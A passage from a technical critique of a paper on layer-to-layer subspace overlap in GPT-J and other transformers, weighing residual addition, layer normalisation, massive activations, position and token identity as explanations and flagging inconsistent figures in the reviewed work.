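The companion paper helps explain the drop. Thomas goes through the tokens in order and calls a token representative if the cosine between its vector and every earlier token's vector is below 0.91 in absolute value. In OPT, all 512 tokens are representative at layer 0. Only one is at layers 1 and 5, so all the vectors there point in nearly the same direction. The number rises to 37 at layer 10 and 239 at layer 20.

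When all the vectors are nearly parallel, a small residual can hold much of what distinguishes one token from another. Suppose every vector lies 8 degrees away from a common direction. The remaining component then contains everything that differs between the tokens but has only 14 percent of the vector's length, and a gate with ε = 0.15 could discard a lot of it. This may be why OPT's perplexity at k = 64 rises 3.8-fold with ε = 0.05 and 84-fold with ε = 0.15, even though the gate drops only components that are short relative to the whole vector. At k = 128, perplexity stays within 2 percent of the original.

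Thomas attributes OPT's unusual early layers to its learned position embeddings, which are vectors that the model adds to the token embeddings to mark each token's place in the text. GPT-2 also adds learned position embeddings, although Thomas writes that it handles position inside the attention computation, as GPT-J does. GPT-2 still keeps 354 representative tokens at layer 1, so the type of position embedding cannot be the whole explanation.

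The companion paper also tracks whether the same tokens remain representative from layer to layer. It divides the number of tokens that are representative at both layers by the number that are representative at one or both. This ratio averages 0.86 in GPT-2, 0.94 in GPT-J and 0.83 in OPT. Thomas attributes both this stability and the subspace overlap to the fact that each block nearly preserves the distances between token vectors.

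A block can preserve every distance and still rotate all the vectors into a new subspace, and GPT-J's first block comes close to doing so. Between layers 0 and 1, all 69 representative tokens stay representative and the measure is 0.86, but the subspace overlap is 0.111. The stable token sets in GPT-2 and OPT therefore cannot substitute for the overlaps that Thomas did not list.

### Did the text repeat itself?

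The 512-token input probably contains only about 70 different tokens, far below the limit of about 128 that the residual ratios at GPT-J's layer 0 suggest. Only 69 tokens are representative at that layer, and repeats never are, since their vectors are identical. The estimate would be too low if many different tokens had almost parallel embeddings. English prose of that length would normally have more than 200 different tokens, and a mixture of four subjects should have more.

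Perplexity gives the same impression. Thomas reports a baseline of 1.73 for both GPT-2 and GPT-J, and 1.83 for OPT. On ordinary Wikipedia text, Quemy measured 29.3 for the same small GPT-2, and the original perplexity in Salfati's experiments was 47. GPT-J has about 50 times as many parameters as this GPT-2 and should predict ordinary prose much better. But even a small model can predict repetitive text well by copying what came before.

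The published figures fit a text made of six copies of a passage of about 85 tokens. If GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29.3 on the first copy and predicted the other five perfectly, its perplexity on the whole text would be the sixth root of 29.3, or about 1.76. A passage of 85 tokens could easily contain about 70 distinct tokens. The repetition is an inference from these figures, as Thomas describes the input only as "diverse English text".

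Repetition would make the evidence weaker than evidence from 512 tokens of varied text. The copies would not give identical vectors at every layer, since later copies have more context, and GPT-J has 261 representative tokens by layer 11. But all the subspaces would still come from a few sentences, in a model that is mostly copying. Thomas writes that the coherence holds across diverse text, but all four subjects were in one sequence, and the paper gives no separate overlaps for them.

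### Conflicting figures for the gate

The speedup Thomas reports for GPT-J, a 15.6-fold reduction in weight reads, is inconsistent with the layer-by-layer results. At k = 256 and ε = 0.10, 53 percent of tokens pass the gate at layer 15 and 86 percent at layer 27. Even if every token passed at the other 26 layers, the average would be 97.8 percent, below the reported average of 99.8 percent. Weight reads would then fall by at most about 12-fold.

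The residual ratios conflict too. For the final layer of GPT-J at k = 128, one table has 0.173 and another has 0.126. For layer 20, the body text gives 0.207 and a table gives 0.162. These differences could arise if Thomas combined results from several runs or texts, which would also explain the two baseline perplexities.

The overlaps appear in only one table, so they can't be checked against a second set of values. An error of a few hundredths would not affect the contrast between 0.111 at the first transition and more than 0.9 later, but it would matter for finer comparisons, such as whether layers 22 and 23 overlap more than the last two layers do. The measurements come from a single text and were not repeated, so a difference between 0.980 and 0.968 is too small to interpret.

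## Why would consecutive layers overlap?

Consecutive layers probably overlap mainly because each block adds its output to the vectors it receives. If the addition is small enough, the strongest directions can turn only slightly. Thomas instead attributes the overlap to the blocks' smoothness, but a smooth function can move a subspace anywhere.

### Smoothness does not produce overlap

Thomas treats a block as a function that takes one token's vector and returns another. The function is Lipschitz-continuous, so it cannot stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. It therefore maps a k-dimensional manifold to one of at most k dimensions. Thomas concludes that the next layer's activation subspace is approximately the image of the current layer's, and presents the high cosines as confirmation.

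Even if all of that held, the image could point in any direction. For example, swapping coordinates 1 to 32 with coordinates 33 to 64 is a rotation, so it is smooth and preserves every distance. But if the activations lie in the first 32 coordinates, the swap moves them to the next 32, and the overlap is 0. GPT-J's first block is no less smooth than the others, yet the overlap across it is only 0.11. Thomas attributes this to a discontinuity between the embedding table and the first block, but layers 0 and 1 are that block's input and output, so the smoothness argument should apply to them too.

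The number of dimensions of a manifold also differs from the number of dimensions it spans. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the points

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 16t, sin 16t)

trace a smooth closed curve. The curve is one-dimensional, but it spans all 32 coordinates equally. A smooth function can bend an ordinary circle into this shape, and so turn a two-dimensional activation subspace into a 32-dimensional one. For a single text, the manifold's dimension is not even a testable claim, because a smooth curve can pass through any 512 points.

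The third problem is that attention makes a block a function of all the token vectors together rather than of one. If each of 512 tokens can vary in 32 dimensions, the combined input can vary in 16,384, so the smoothness argument sets no useful limit in a 4096-dimensional space.

*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) separates the effect of smoothness from that of addition by comparing small nine-layer image classifiers with and without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With residual connections, CKA, which ignores rotations, and cosine similarity, which does not, gave similar results when each layer was compared with the final layer. Without them, the two measures disagreed, as they would if layers had similar content in rotated directions. Both kinds of network apply continuous functions at every layer, but directions stayed comparable only in the networks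 with residual connections.

### How far an addition can turn a subspace

Write X for the activation matrix at one layer and Y for the matrix at the next. Leaving layer normalisation aside for now, Y = X + E, where row t of E is the block update for token t. Per-Åke Wedin proved in 1972 that E can turn the activation subspace only so far. Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, states the theorem in terms of principal angles, and *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) gives a simple form of it:

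sin θ_max ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ_k(X) − σ_{k+1}(Y))

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, which measures the most that the updates add along any single direction. The denominator is the spectral gap, the difference in strength between the weakest direction that the subspace includes at one layer and the strongest direction that it leaves out at the next. The bound holds only when this gap is positive.

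Suppose σ₃₂(X) = 10, σ₃₃(Y) = 5 and ‖E‖ = 2. The ratio is 2/5 = 0.4, so the largest angle has a sine of at most 0.4 and a cosine of at least √(1 − 0.16), or about 0.92. All 32 cosines, and therefore their mean, are at least that large.

If σ₃₃(Y) is 9.9 instead of 5, the ratio becomes 20. A sine can't be greater than 1, so the bound gives no information. The update is the same size, but directions 32 and 33 are now almost equally strong, so a small change could swap them.

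Such an exchange may hardly matter. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need a Singular Value Gap* (Drineas and Ipsen, 2018) shows that a subspace can remain a good approximation even when its angles are unstable. In the example, the old subspace approximates Y with a spectral-norm error at most 2‖E‖ above the smallest possible, whatever the gap.

The formula uses singular values from both layers. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that uses only those of X but subtracts ‖E‖ from the gap, because the update can strengthen direction 33 by that much. If 10 and 5 were both singular values of X, the guaranteed cosine would drop from 0.92 to about 0.75.

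How far the subspace can move depends on the size of the update relative to the gap at the cut-off, which may be far smaller than the token vectors. If σ₁ is 1000 and σ₃₂ is 10, an update with ‖E‖ = 20 is only 2 percent of σ₁, but it could still replace the 32nd direction. An update of the same total length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is less disruptive if it is spread over many directions, because its largest singular value is smaller. For a random matrix of 512 by 4096, the largest singular value is only about 6 percent of the total length. Some large updates don't move the subspace at all, such as E = X, which doubles every vector.

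Thomas does not list singular values, so the bound cannot be checked against GPT-J directly. But the bound and the reported cosines together imply a minimum difference between the matrices, relative to the gap. The smallest of the 32 cosines between layers 22 and 23 is 0.954, which corresponds to a sine of 0.30. If the gap was positive, the difference between the two matrices must therefore have been at least 0.3 times the gap.

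### What layer normalisation changes

Because Thomas compares the matrices after layer normalisation, the layers' different gains can turn the subspace too. To see by how much, divide one layer's gain by the other's in every coordinate, and let a be the smallest ratio and b the largest. If the activations lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace and the biases are zero, the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result on stretched vectors, guarantees that every principal cosine is at least

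2√(ab) / (a + b)

This is 0.98 when the ratios differ by a factor of up to 1.5, 0.87 for a factor of 3, and 0.57 for a factor of 10. Moderately different gains therefore reduce overlap only slightly. However, real activations extend beyond k dimensions, so uneven gains can also change which directions are strongest, and then the spectral gap matters again.

Normalisation also divides out the length of the stream, so an update of fixed length turns the normalised vector less as the stream grows. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT models the stream is much longer than the updates the attention and feed-forward parts add to it, except in the first layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) likewise reports that cosines between neighbouring states are often close to 1 in Llama and Qwen models. The first-layer exception fits the low overlap that Thomas found there in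 GPT-J.

### Would an untrained model show the same overlap?

If addition is the main cause, a network with random weights should have high overlaps too. A simple model gives an idea of how high. Suppose that the embeddings are very short, and that every block adds an update of the same length, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. After l blocks, the squared length of the stream is l times that of one update, and the next block adds one more. The cosine between the old and the new vector is then

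√( l / (l + 1) )

If each block also maps the k directions in use to k new ones and stretches them all equally, every principal cosine has this value. The formula gives 0, 0.71, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98 for the transitions out of layers 0, 1, 8, 16 and 22. Thomas measured 0.11, 0.82, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98.

The agreement is surprisingly close for such a crude model, but it doesn't show that GPT-J works this way. In the model, overlap rises from near 0 to 0.98 without any learning. Each block adds something entirely new, with no tendency to preserve directions, and the overlap rises only because each update is a smaller share of a growing sum.

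The assumptions look realistic for untrained networks. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measured how straight a path each token's vector takes through the layers. The measure rescales every step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, and a path of L perpendicular steps scores √L. Untrained models averaged 6.54, about what perpendicular steps would give in a 43-layer model, and their steps had nearly equal lengths. Trained models averaged 4.25, and the length of their vectors mostly grew exponentially with depth. The simple model therefore describes an untrained network better than a trained one like GPT-J, so some of the numerical agreement is probably luck.

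Thomas claims that the blocks have learned to preserve the principal directions. Supporting this claim would require finding a lower overlap in the same architecture with random weights, but Thomas reports only trained models. The paper does say that the result persists when the basis is recomputed from random restarts.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) provide the closest available control in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, which studies OLMo 3 7B before and after training. They used each block's Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how a small change in the block's input changes its output. Its singular value decomposition, J = USVᵀ, pairs input directions (the columns of V) with output directions (the columns of U), ordered by how strongly the block amplifies them. They took the 64 most amplified input directions and calculated their mean squared cosine with the matching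 64 output directions. J maps the first set to the second, so this measures the overlap between a subspace and its own image under the linearised block. The chance level is 64/4096, or 0.016.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–19 | Layers 20–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

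In the untrained model, the first block scores 0.016, exactly at chance, and later blocks leave the directions almost where they were. Even before training, this profile resembles that of the overlaps in GPT-J. Training lowered the scores at every depth, so OLMo's blocks learned to turn the directions more. The comparison with GPT-J is indirect because the scores concern the directions that a block amplifies most, rather than those in which the activations are strongest. Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each block on one token at a time, which leaves out the influence of other tokens.

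*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared the last-token vectors of different sequences in randomly initialised GPT models. The vectors grew more alike with depth, and faster in the full model than in one with only feed-forward parts. They stayed perpendicular in a model with only attention. A direction common to many tokens can therefore arise without training, although it accounts for only one of the 32 cosines.

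*Flag Varieties* (2026) found the opposite for the subspaces of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a block's attention part. In GPT-2, the overlap between heads of the same layer rose from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. In a randomly initialised GPT-2 it stayed at the chance level of 64/768, or 0.083, so the overlap in the trained model is learned. Chance-level overlap is expected before training because the weights of different heads start out as independent random numbers. Activations at neighbouring layers, however, are never independent, because the later layer's matrix is the earlier layer's plus an update.

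The evidence so far suggests that most of the overlap comes from addition. None of these studies measured the overlap of activation subspaces in an untrained model, so how much training adds or removes is unknown.

### Nearly linear steps between layers

The same distinction applies to a well-known result from 2024. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map could predict the vectors at one layer from those at the layer before. They centred both matrices, scaled them to total length 1, found the best map A, and subtracted the remaining squared error from 1:

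linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

"Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear" measures how well a linear map predicts a block's output, Y, from its input, X. The score was about 0.99 in models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. It fell considerably when the map predicted the block's update, Y − X, instead of Y. The paper attributes the difference to the small size of the updates, which leave Y close to X.

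Suppose the update is a fifth as long as the output, and no linear map can predict any part of it. Guessing that Y equals X still leaves a squared error of only 0.2², or 0.04, so the linearity score is at least 0.96. A block can therefore score near 1 even if its update is entirely nonlinear.

Linearity does not imply overlap either, because A can be any matrix. The rotation that swaps coordinates 1 to 32 with 33 to 64 is linear, so it would score 1 for linearity but have an overlap of 0. Small additions keep A close to the identity, which makes both measures high.

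Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, made the comparison with the identity explicit. For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted a single linear map to all the layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model. The map explained about 99 percent of the variance for transitions between layers 3 and 33. It explained none for the first transition, 35 and 48 percent for the next two, and 73 percent for the last. Seven models from the Qwen and Llama families showed the same pattern.

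On five of the subjects, the fitted map had a mean relative error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for copying the previous layer's state unchanged. Fitting thousands of free parameters removed only about a fifth of the copying error, so most of the predictability comes from the running sum.

Training seems to reduce linearity, at least at first. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score of the full stream fell during pretraining in every model whose checkpoints they examined. When they trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed each token's vectors at neighbouring layers to point the same way, the block updates became less linear and average benchmark results improved. A model can evidently keep its vectors well aligned from layer to layer while its block updates become more nonlinear.

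### Do neighbouring blocks use the same directions?

Even if addition explains most of the overlap, training might also coordinate what neighbouring blocks add. Two studies of Jacobians appear to disagree about this. Aubry and colleagues found that the leading singular vectors of different blocks align in more than 30 trained models, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that alignment between adjacent blocks was mostly near chance.

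The two studies compared different pairs of directions. Aubry and colleagues subtracted the identity to get R = J − I, which describes only what the block adds. They then tested whether two blocks have matching input directions and matching output directions, meaning that both respond to the same changes in the same way. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the output directions of one block with the input directions of the next, to see whether the second block responds to what the first one writes.

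Suppose two neighbouring blocks both read along e₁ and write along e₂. Their inputs match and their outputs match, so Aubry and colleagues' measure is at its maximum of 1. But the first block writes along e₂ while the second reads along e₁, so the alignment that Fernando and Guitchounts measure is 0. If the second block instead reads along e₂ and writes along e₃, Aubry and colleagues' measure is 0 and Fernando and Guitchounts' is 1. One measure can therefore be high and the other near 0 in the same model without any contradiction.

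Keeping or removing the identity also changes the result. For the full Jacobian J, Fernando and Guitchounts report alignment of 1.05 times chance in Llama, 0.64 times in Gemma 4 E4B and 2.0 times in trained OLMo. Alignment can be at chance even when neighbouring layers share an activation subspace. If a block passed every vector on unchanged, J would be the identity, which amplifies all directions equally. Its 64 "leading" directions would then be arbitrary, and their alignment with the next block's would be at chance, although the activation subspace had not changed. Untrained OLMo comes close to this case, with near-identity blocks after the first and alignment of 1.00 times chance.

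With the identity subtracted, alignment in trained OLMo was 3.8 times chance, up from 1.0 before training. It peaked between layers 6 and 14, where the mean squared cosine was 0.09 to 0.15. So some of OLMo's blocks did come to read what the previous block writes during training, though most directions still do not match. Llama reached only 1.2 times chance and had no such peak.

The matching that Aubry and colleagues describe is more relevant to subspace coherence. It was absent in untrained models, grew throughout the training of two Pythia models and became strongest between adjacent layers. If neighbouring blocks write to the same output directions, their updates accumulate in those directions instead of adding new ones. The activation subspace would then be stable partly because of training, not just because of the residual addition. The straighter paths in trained models are consistent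 with this. However, a Jacobian describes how a block responds to small changes in its input, and the block's update may lie mostly in other directions.

### A shared subspace in the weights

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models over slow internet connections, suggests another way training could confine the updates. Each update in a block is the output of one of two weight matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feed-forward part. Ignoring biases, the update must lie in the span of that matrix's rows. If the rows of all these matrices lay in one low-dimensional subspace, everything in the stream except the initial embedding would lie there too.

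Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the stable rank of the matrices in an eight-layer model with 2 billion parameters fell sharply during training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is low when a few directions dominate. The activations had high rank until the researchers subtracted the token and position embeddings.

The matrices can each have low rank without sharing a subspace. An eight-layer model has 16 of them, and if each used 50 different directions, the updates would span 800 dimensions. Ramasinghe and colleagues force the weights to share a subspace during training. Their models learned almost as well as unconstrained ones, so a language model can work with all its updates in one small subspace. Measuring the principal angles between the leading output directions of neighbouring blocks' weight matrices in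 GPT-J could test whether ordinary training leads to anything similar, without running any text through the model.

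## Which directions do neighbouring layers share?

Neighbouring layers of GPT-J probably share mostly directions that distinguish one token from another. Residual addition can carry any direction from one layer to the next, so it does not explain which 32 directions enter the comparison. The other candidates are the mean activation, massive activations, token position and directions that are active on most tokens. The mean and the massive activations supply only one or two directions each, far too few to account for most of the 32.

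Thomas's minimum cosines imply that whatever layers 22 and 23 share spans about 32 dimensions. Even the worst-matched of the 32 directions turns by only about 17 degrees between these layers. If two of the cosines were exactly 1 because their directions are the same in every text, the other 30 would still average 0.979, compared with 0.980 for all 32. Early layers match less completely. Between layers 3 and 4, the mean cosine is 0.881, but the minimum is 0.493, a turn of 60 degrees.

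### The mean activation

The mean activation, the average of all the token vectors at a layer, is long when the blocks add something similar to every token. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that a network might learn to rely on its average updates as a fixed bias. Such a component stays in the running sum unless later blocks outweigh it. In Thomas's data, the mean also includes the bias from layer normalisation, which differs from layer to layer, so it need not persist and could even lower the overlap.

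If every token's vector consists of a common part of length 3 and a perpendicular individual part of length 1, the common part holds 90 percent of the squared length, and two tokens with unrelated individual parts have a cosine of 0.9. Researchers call such vectors anisotropic, meaning that they lie much more along some directions than others. OPT's early layers are a more extreme case, with all the vectors nearly parallel. But the mean accounts for only one of the 32 cosines, however long it is.

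Keeping the mean suits Thomas's purpose, since the weights multiply the whole vector, not just its deviation from the average. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) also leaves its data uncentred, so that the origin stays in place in its plots. But the mean mostly gets in the way of finding out what the layers have learned about a particular text.

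### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, usually at the first token. When Ning and colleagues fed a LLaMA model one vocabulary entry at a time, the vast majority produced very long vectors, so the effect depends mainly on a token being first in the input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where these values come from. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes them into the stream. Its output in each affected coordinate is roughly

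λ (s · x)²

where x is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Only vectors that point close to s produce extreme values. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions, which means that the spikes lie along a single direction. Later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these coordinates. The spikes therefore persist through simple addition until the 31st of the 32 layers cancels them by adding nearly the opposite values.

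One very long vector can take over the decomposition of the raw stream. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Here M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the total squared length of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first. The first token's direction captures M + αR of the squared length, so σ₁², the most that any single direction can capture, is at least M + αR. If the first vector has length 1000 and the other 511 each have length 1, the leading direction captures at least 99.9 percent of the total squared length.

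In the same paper, the researchers tested the effect in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

Layer normalisation largely undoes this dominance. Once all 512 vectors have the same length, a first-token vector perpendicular to the rest accounts for only 1/512 of the total squared length, or about 0.2 percent, so its direction might not even rank among the 32 strongest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports results consistent with this. In Pythia-160M, the strongest direction held 93 percent of the variance at layer 3 and 64 percent after the last block, but only 6 percent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it held about 4 to 5 percent throughout, so the dominance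 comes from training. Thomas also measured after normalisation, so massive activations probably have little effect on the overlaps in GPT-J.

They matter a great deal for anyone who repeats the comparison on the raw stream, and centring will not remove them. Subtracting the average of 512 vectors takes away only 1/512 of a lone spike. Delisle and Tan did centre their data, and the strongest direction still held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the affected models. Dropping the first token works for some models but not for others:

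| Model | Variance in the strongest direction, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In Pythia and Qwen, tokens after the first must also have massive activations. In Gemma, the strongest direction's share falls to 14.9 percent when special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, are also left out. The marker also matters in Llama, where without it the share is still 91 percent after the first position is left out.

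Extra tokens with massive activations would not fill many more of the 32 places. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation turns such tokens into nearly constant vectors, so several of them would still span roughly one direction.

### Outliers and covariance similarity

Outliers do far more damage to measures that weight directions by their variance. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices A and B of two layers with

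similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 1000, and each has 31 more directions with a variance of 1, all perpendicular to those of the other layer. The overlap at k = 32 is only 0.03, but the covariance similarity is above 0.9999. If the layers instead share the 31 weak directions and not the strong one, the overlap is 0.97 and the covariance similarity is 0.00003.

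This problem occurs in Pythia 12B, where layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions that dominated the covariance. With those dimensions removed, the similarity declined smoothly as the distance between layers grew. Neighbouring layers were therefore still alike for reasons other than the outliers, which is the best evidence so far that something similar holds for GPT-J. In GPT-J, two outlier dimensions could account for only 2 of the 32 cosines, or 0.06 of the mean.

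Belrose and colleagues trained a "tuned lens" for each layer, a linear map plus a constant that lets the model's final readout work on that layer's vectors. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest increase in loss. The increase tended to be larger when the two layers' covariance similarity was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

### Token position

Position can supply more directions than either the mean or the massive activations. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran thousands of texts through several models and split each vector into four parts:

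vector = overall mean + position + context + remainder

The position part is the average vector at that position across all texts, minus the overall mean. The context part is the average vector of that text, minus the overall mean. Song and Zhong left out the first token because it distorts the results.

The position vectors formed a smooth, often spiral-shaped curve at nearly every layer. Because nearby positions have similar vectors, the curve consists mainly of a few slow waves and so lies mostly in a few dimensions. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7 percent of the pattern of similarities between positions. The estimated rank of the position vectors was 9 to 15 in GPT-2 and 6 to 11 in Llama 2. If ten position directions stayed exactly the same from one layer to the next, they could contribute up to 10/32, or 0.31, to the overlap.

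The actual contribution of position in GPT-J is probably much smaller. GPT-J handles position inside the attention computation, as Llama 2 does. On web text, the strongest position direction was on average 84 percent as strong as the strongest direction overall in GPT-2, but only 14 percent as strong in Llama 2. The stable rank of Llama 2's position vectors was also close to 1 at almost every layer listed after the embedding, so most of their squared length lay in one direction. The other position directions may be too weak to reach the top 32.

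Song and Zhong drew each layer's curve along that layer's own two main directions. The pictures would look the same even if every block rotated the curve into a new plane, so a similar curve at every layer does not prove that the layers use the same directions.

They also argue that residual connections cannot explain the consistent shape. When they fed GPT-2 random tokens, the vectors grew about 110-fold from the embedding to the last layer, and the embedding was nearly perpendicular to every later layer. But most of this change in direction happens at the start. The first block lengthened the vectors 11-fold, while the other 11 blocks together lengthened them 10-fold, or by about 23 percent each on average. The position directions at later layers do not come straight from the embedding, but the addition in residual connections could still carry them from one later layer to the next.

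Context adds a few directions of its own. Texts from the same document formed clusters, and the context vectors were nearly perpendicular to the position vectors. Thomas's input covers four subjects, so the differences between their averages span at most three dimensions.

### Token identity

Token identity is the only candidate that could easily fill all 32 places. Repeated tokens start out with identical vectors. If a token occurs n times and its vector has length a and is perpendicular to those of all other tokens, it produces a squared singular value of na². Thomas's input probably has only about 70 different tokens, so each occurs about seven times on average. After normalisation, a typical token type would hold about 1.4 percent of the squared length, seven times as much as an isolated first token. Common words and punctuation marks would hold more.

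GPT-J's later layers cannot share the original embedding directions, because the overlap across the first block is only 0.11. But the first block could replace each embedding with a new vector that also depends mostly on the token. Later blocks would then preserve those new directions while gradually adding context.

Other models keep the input token recognisable through many layers. Belrose and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final readout directly to intermediate vectors, on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers, the top result was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. This is suggestive, but it concerns only directions the readout can detect, which need not be among the strongest.

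In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided GPT-2's activation space into subspaces and looked for information that the model is known to use, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the content of one subspace at a time with its content from another input and measured the effect on the model. They then scored how unevenly the effect was spread across subspaces, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 when a single subspace was responsible. Their division averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on variance. Token information can therefore occupy a fairly distinct subspace, but ranking directions by strength does not isolate it well, so GPT-J's strongest 32 directions may mix token identity with other information.

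### Directions active on most tokens

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Each entry in the list, called a latent, is ideally active on few tokens and corresponds to one recognisable feature.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair describes one line. They also reflect something in the model, not just a quirk of the autoencoder. When the researchers removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, very few dense latents appeared. Removing an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

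What the dense latents encode changes with depth:

- In the early layers, many track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- In the middle layers, some follow the idea under discussion, and their meaning seems to depend on the text. Steering one such pair could push the model's continuation towards the concept that the pair had tracked earlier in the same text.
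- In the last layers, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others regulate how uncertain the prediction is.

Latents that track the distance from the start of the whole text occur throughout the model. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also measured the median principal angle between layers, using the latents active on more than 20 percent of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed strongly from the rest. Neighbouring layers in the middle of Gemma therefore share directions that are often active, and these directions do more than mark the first token.

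A control with 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents at each layer gave median angles near 90 degrees, so the small angles between dense subspaces would not appear for just any set of latents. But the control doesn't show whether non-dense directions persist. Each layer has about 16,000 latents, so two random picks of 100 would share fewer than one on average, even if both layers had identical latents. Matching each latent with its closest counterpart at the next layer would be a fairer test.

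There may be enough dense directions to fill the 32 places in GPT-J. The paper's figures imply about 100 dense latents at Gemma's last layer, or about 50 lines if they all form pairs. Frequent activity can also make up for small size, since a direction active on half of all tokens has as much total squared length as one that is seven times larger but active on only 1 percent. However, apart from one pair close to Gemma's strongest direction, the dense latents had little of their length in the top five directions, so being active often is not enough to make a direction one of the strongest.

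These categories also overlap. A latent that tracks sentence position is both dense and positional, and one that responds to nouns partly encodes token identity. Adding up the categories' possible contributions to the subspace that neighbouring layers share would therefore count some latents twice.

### How to separate the candidates

Removing the candidates one at a time from GPT-J's activations would show how much each contributes. After each step, the researcher would recompute the strongest 32 directions at both layers:

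1. Subtract the mean vector at each layer. If the mean is a single shared direction, the overlap should fall by no more than about 0.03.
2. Drop the first token, along with any other token whose raw vector is more than, say, ten times the median length. This should again cost about 0.03 at most after normalisation, but it could change a variance-weighted measure completely.
3. Subtract the average vector at each position. This requires many texts, because in a single text every position has only one token. The overlap could fall by up to about 0.3 if ten position directions are involved.
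4. Subtract each token's average vector across many contexts. If token identity fills most of the subspace, this step should have the largest effect.

The text should be long and varied, because in a passage that repeats, the place within the passage determines the token, which makes position and token identity hard to tell apart. Running the same steps on vectors taken before and after layer normalisation would also show how much of the result depends on where Thomas collected them.

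A fall in overlap at the last step would need careful interpretation, because the top 32 of the weaker directions that remain may be less stable. If the overlap stayed near 0.95, the shared directions would have to encode something about the context, as Thomas's interpretation requires.

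## Does one subspace persist through the whole depth?

One subspace probably does not persist through the whole depth, but Thomas's overlaps cannot settle the question because they all compare neighbouring layers. Every pair of neighbours can have nearly identical subspaces while the first and last layers have almost nothing in common. Measurements in other models suggest that the subspace changes sharply between the embeddings and the first block's output, that the strongest directions then shift gradually, and that the directions for single concepts often rotate by large angles.

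Thomas claims that a single k-dimensional subspace holds the model's information from the first block to the last, turning gradually from layer to layer. Thomas concludes from this that only a small fraction of each layer's weights matters for a given input. That conclusion would also hold if every layer used its own k directions, so it is not evidence that one subspace persists.

### How small turns add up

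Suppose a direction turns by 14 degrees at each layer, so that neighbouring layers always have a cosine of 0.97. How far it has moved after several layers depends on where the turns go:

- If they all continue in one plane, the angles add up. Six turns make 84 degrees.
- If each turn goes towards a fresh direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply. Six turns give 0.97⁶, or 0.83.
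- If each turn undoes the one before, the direction never gets more than 14 degrees away.

| Steps | Turns continue in one plane | Each turn goes in a fresh direction | Turns cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
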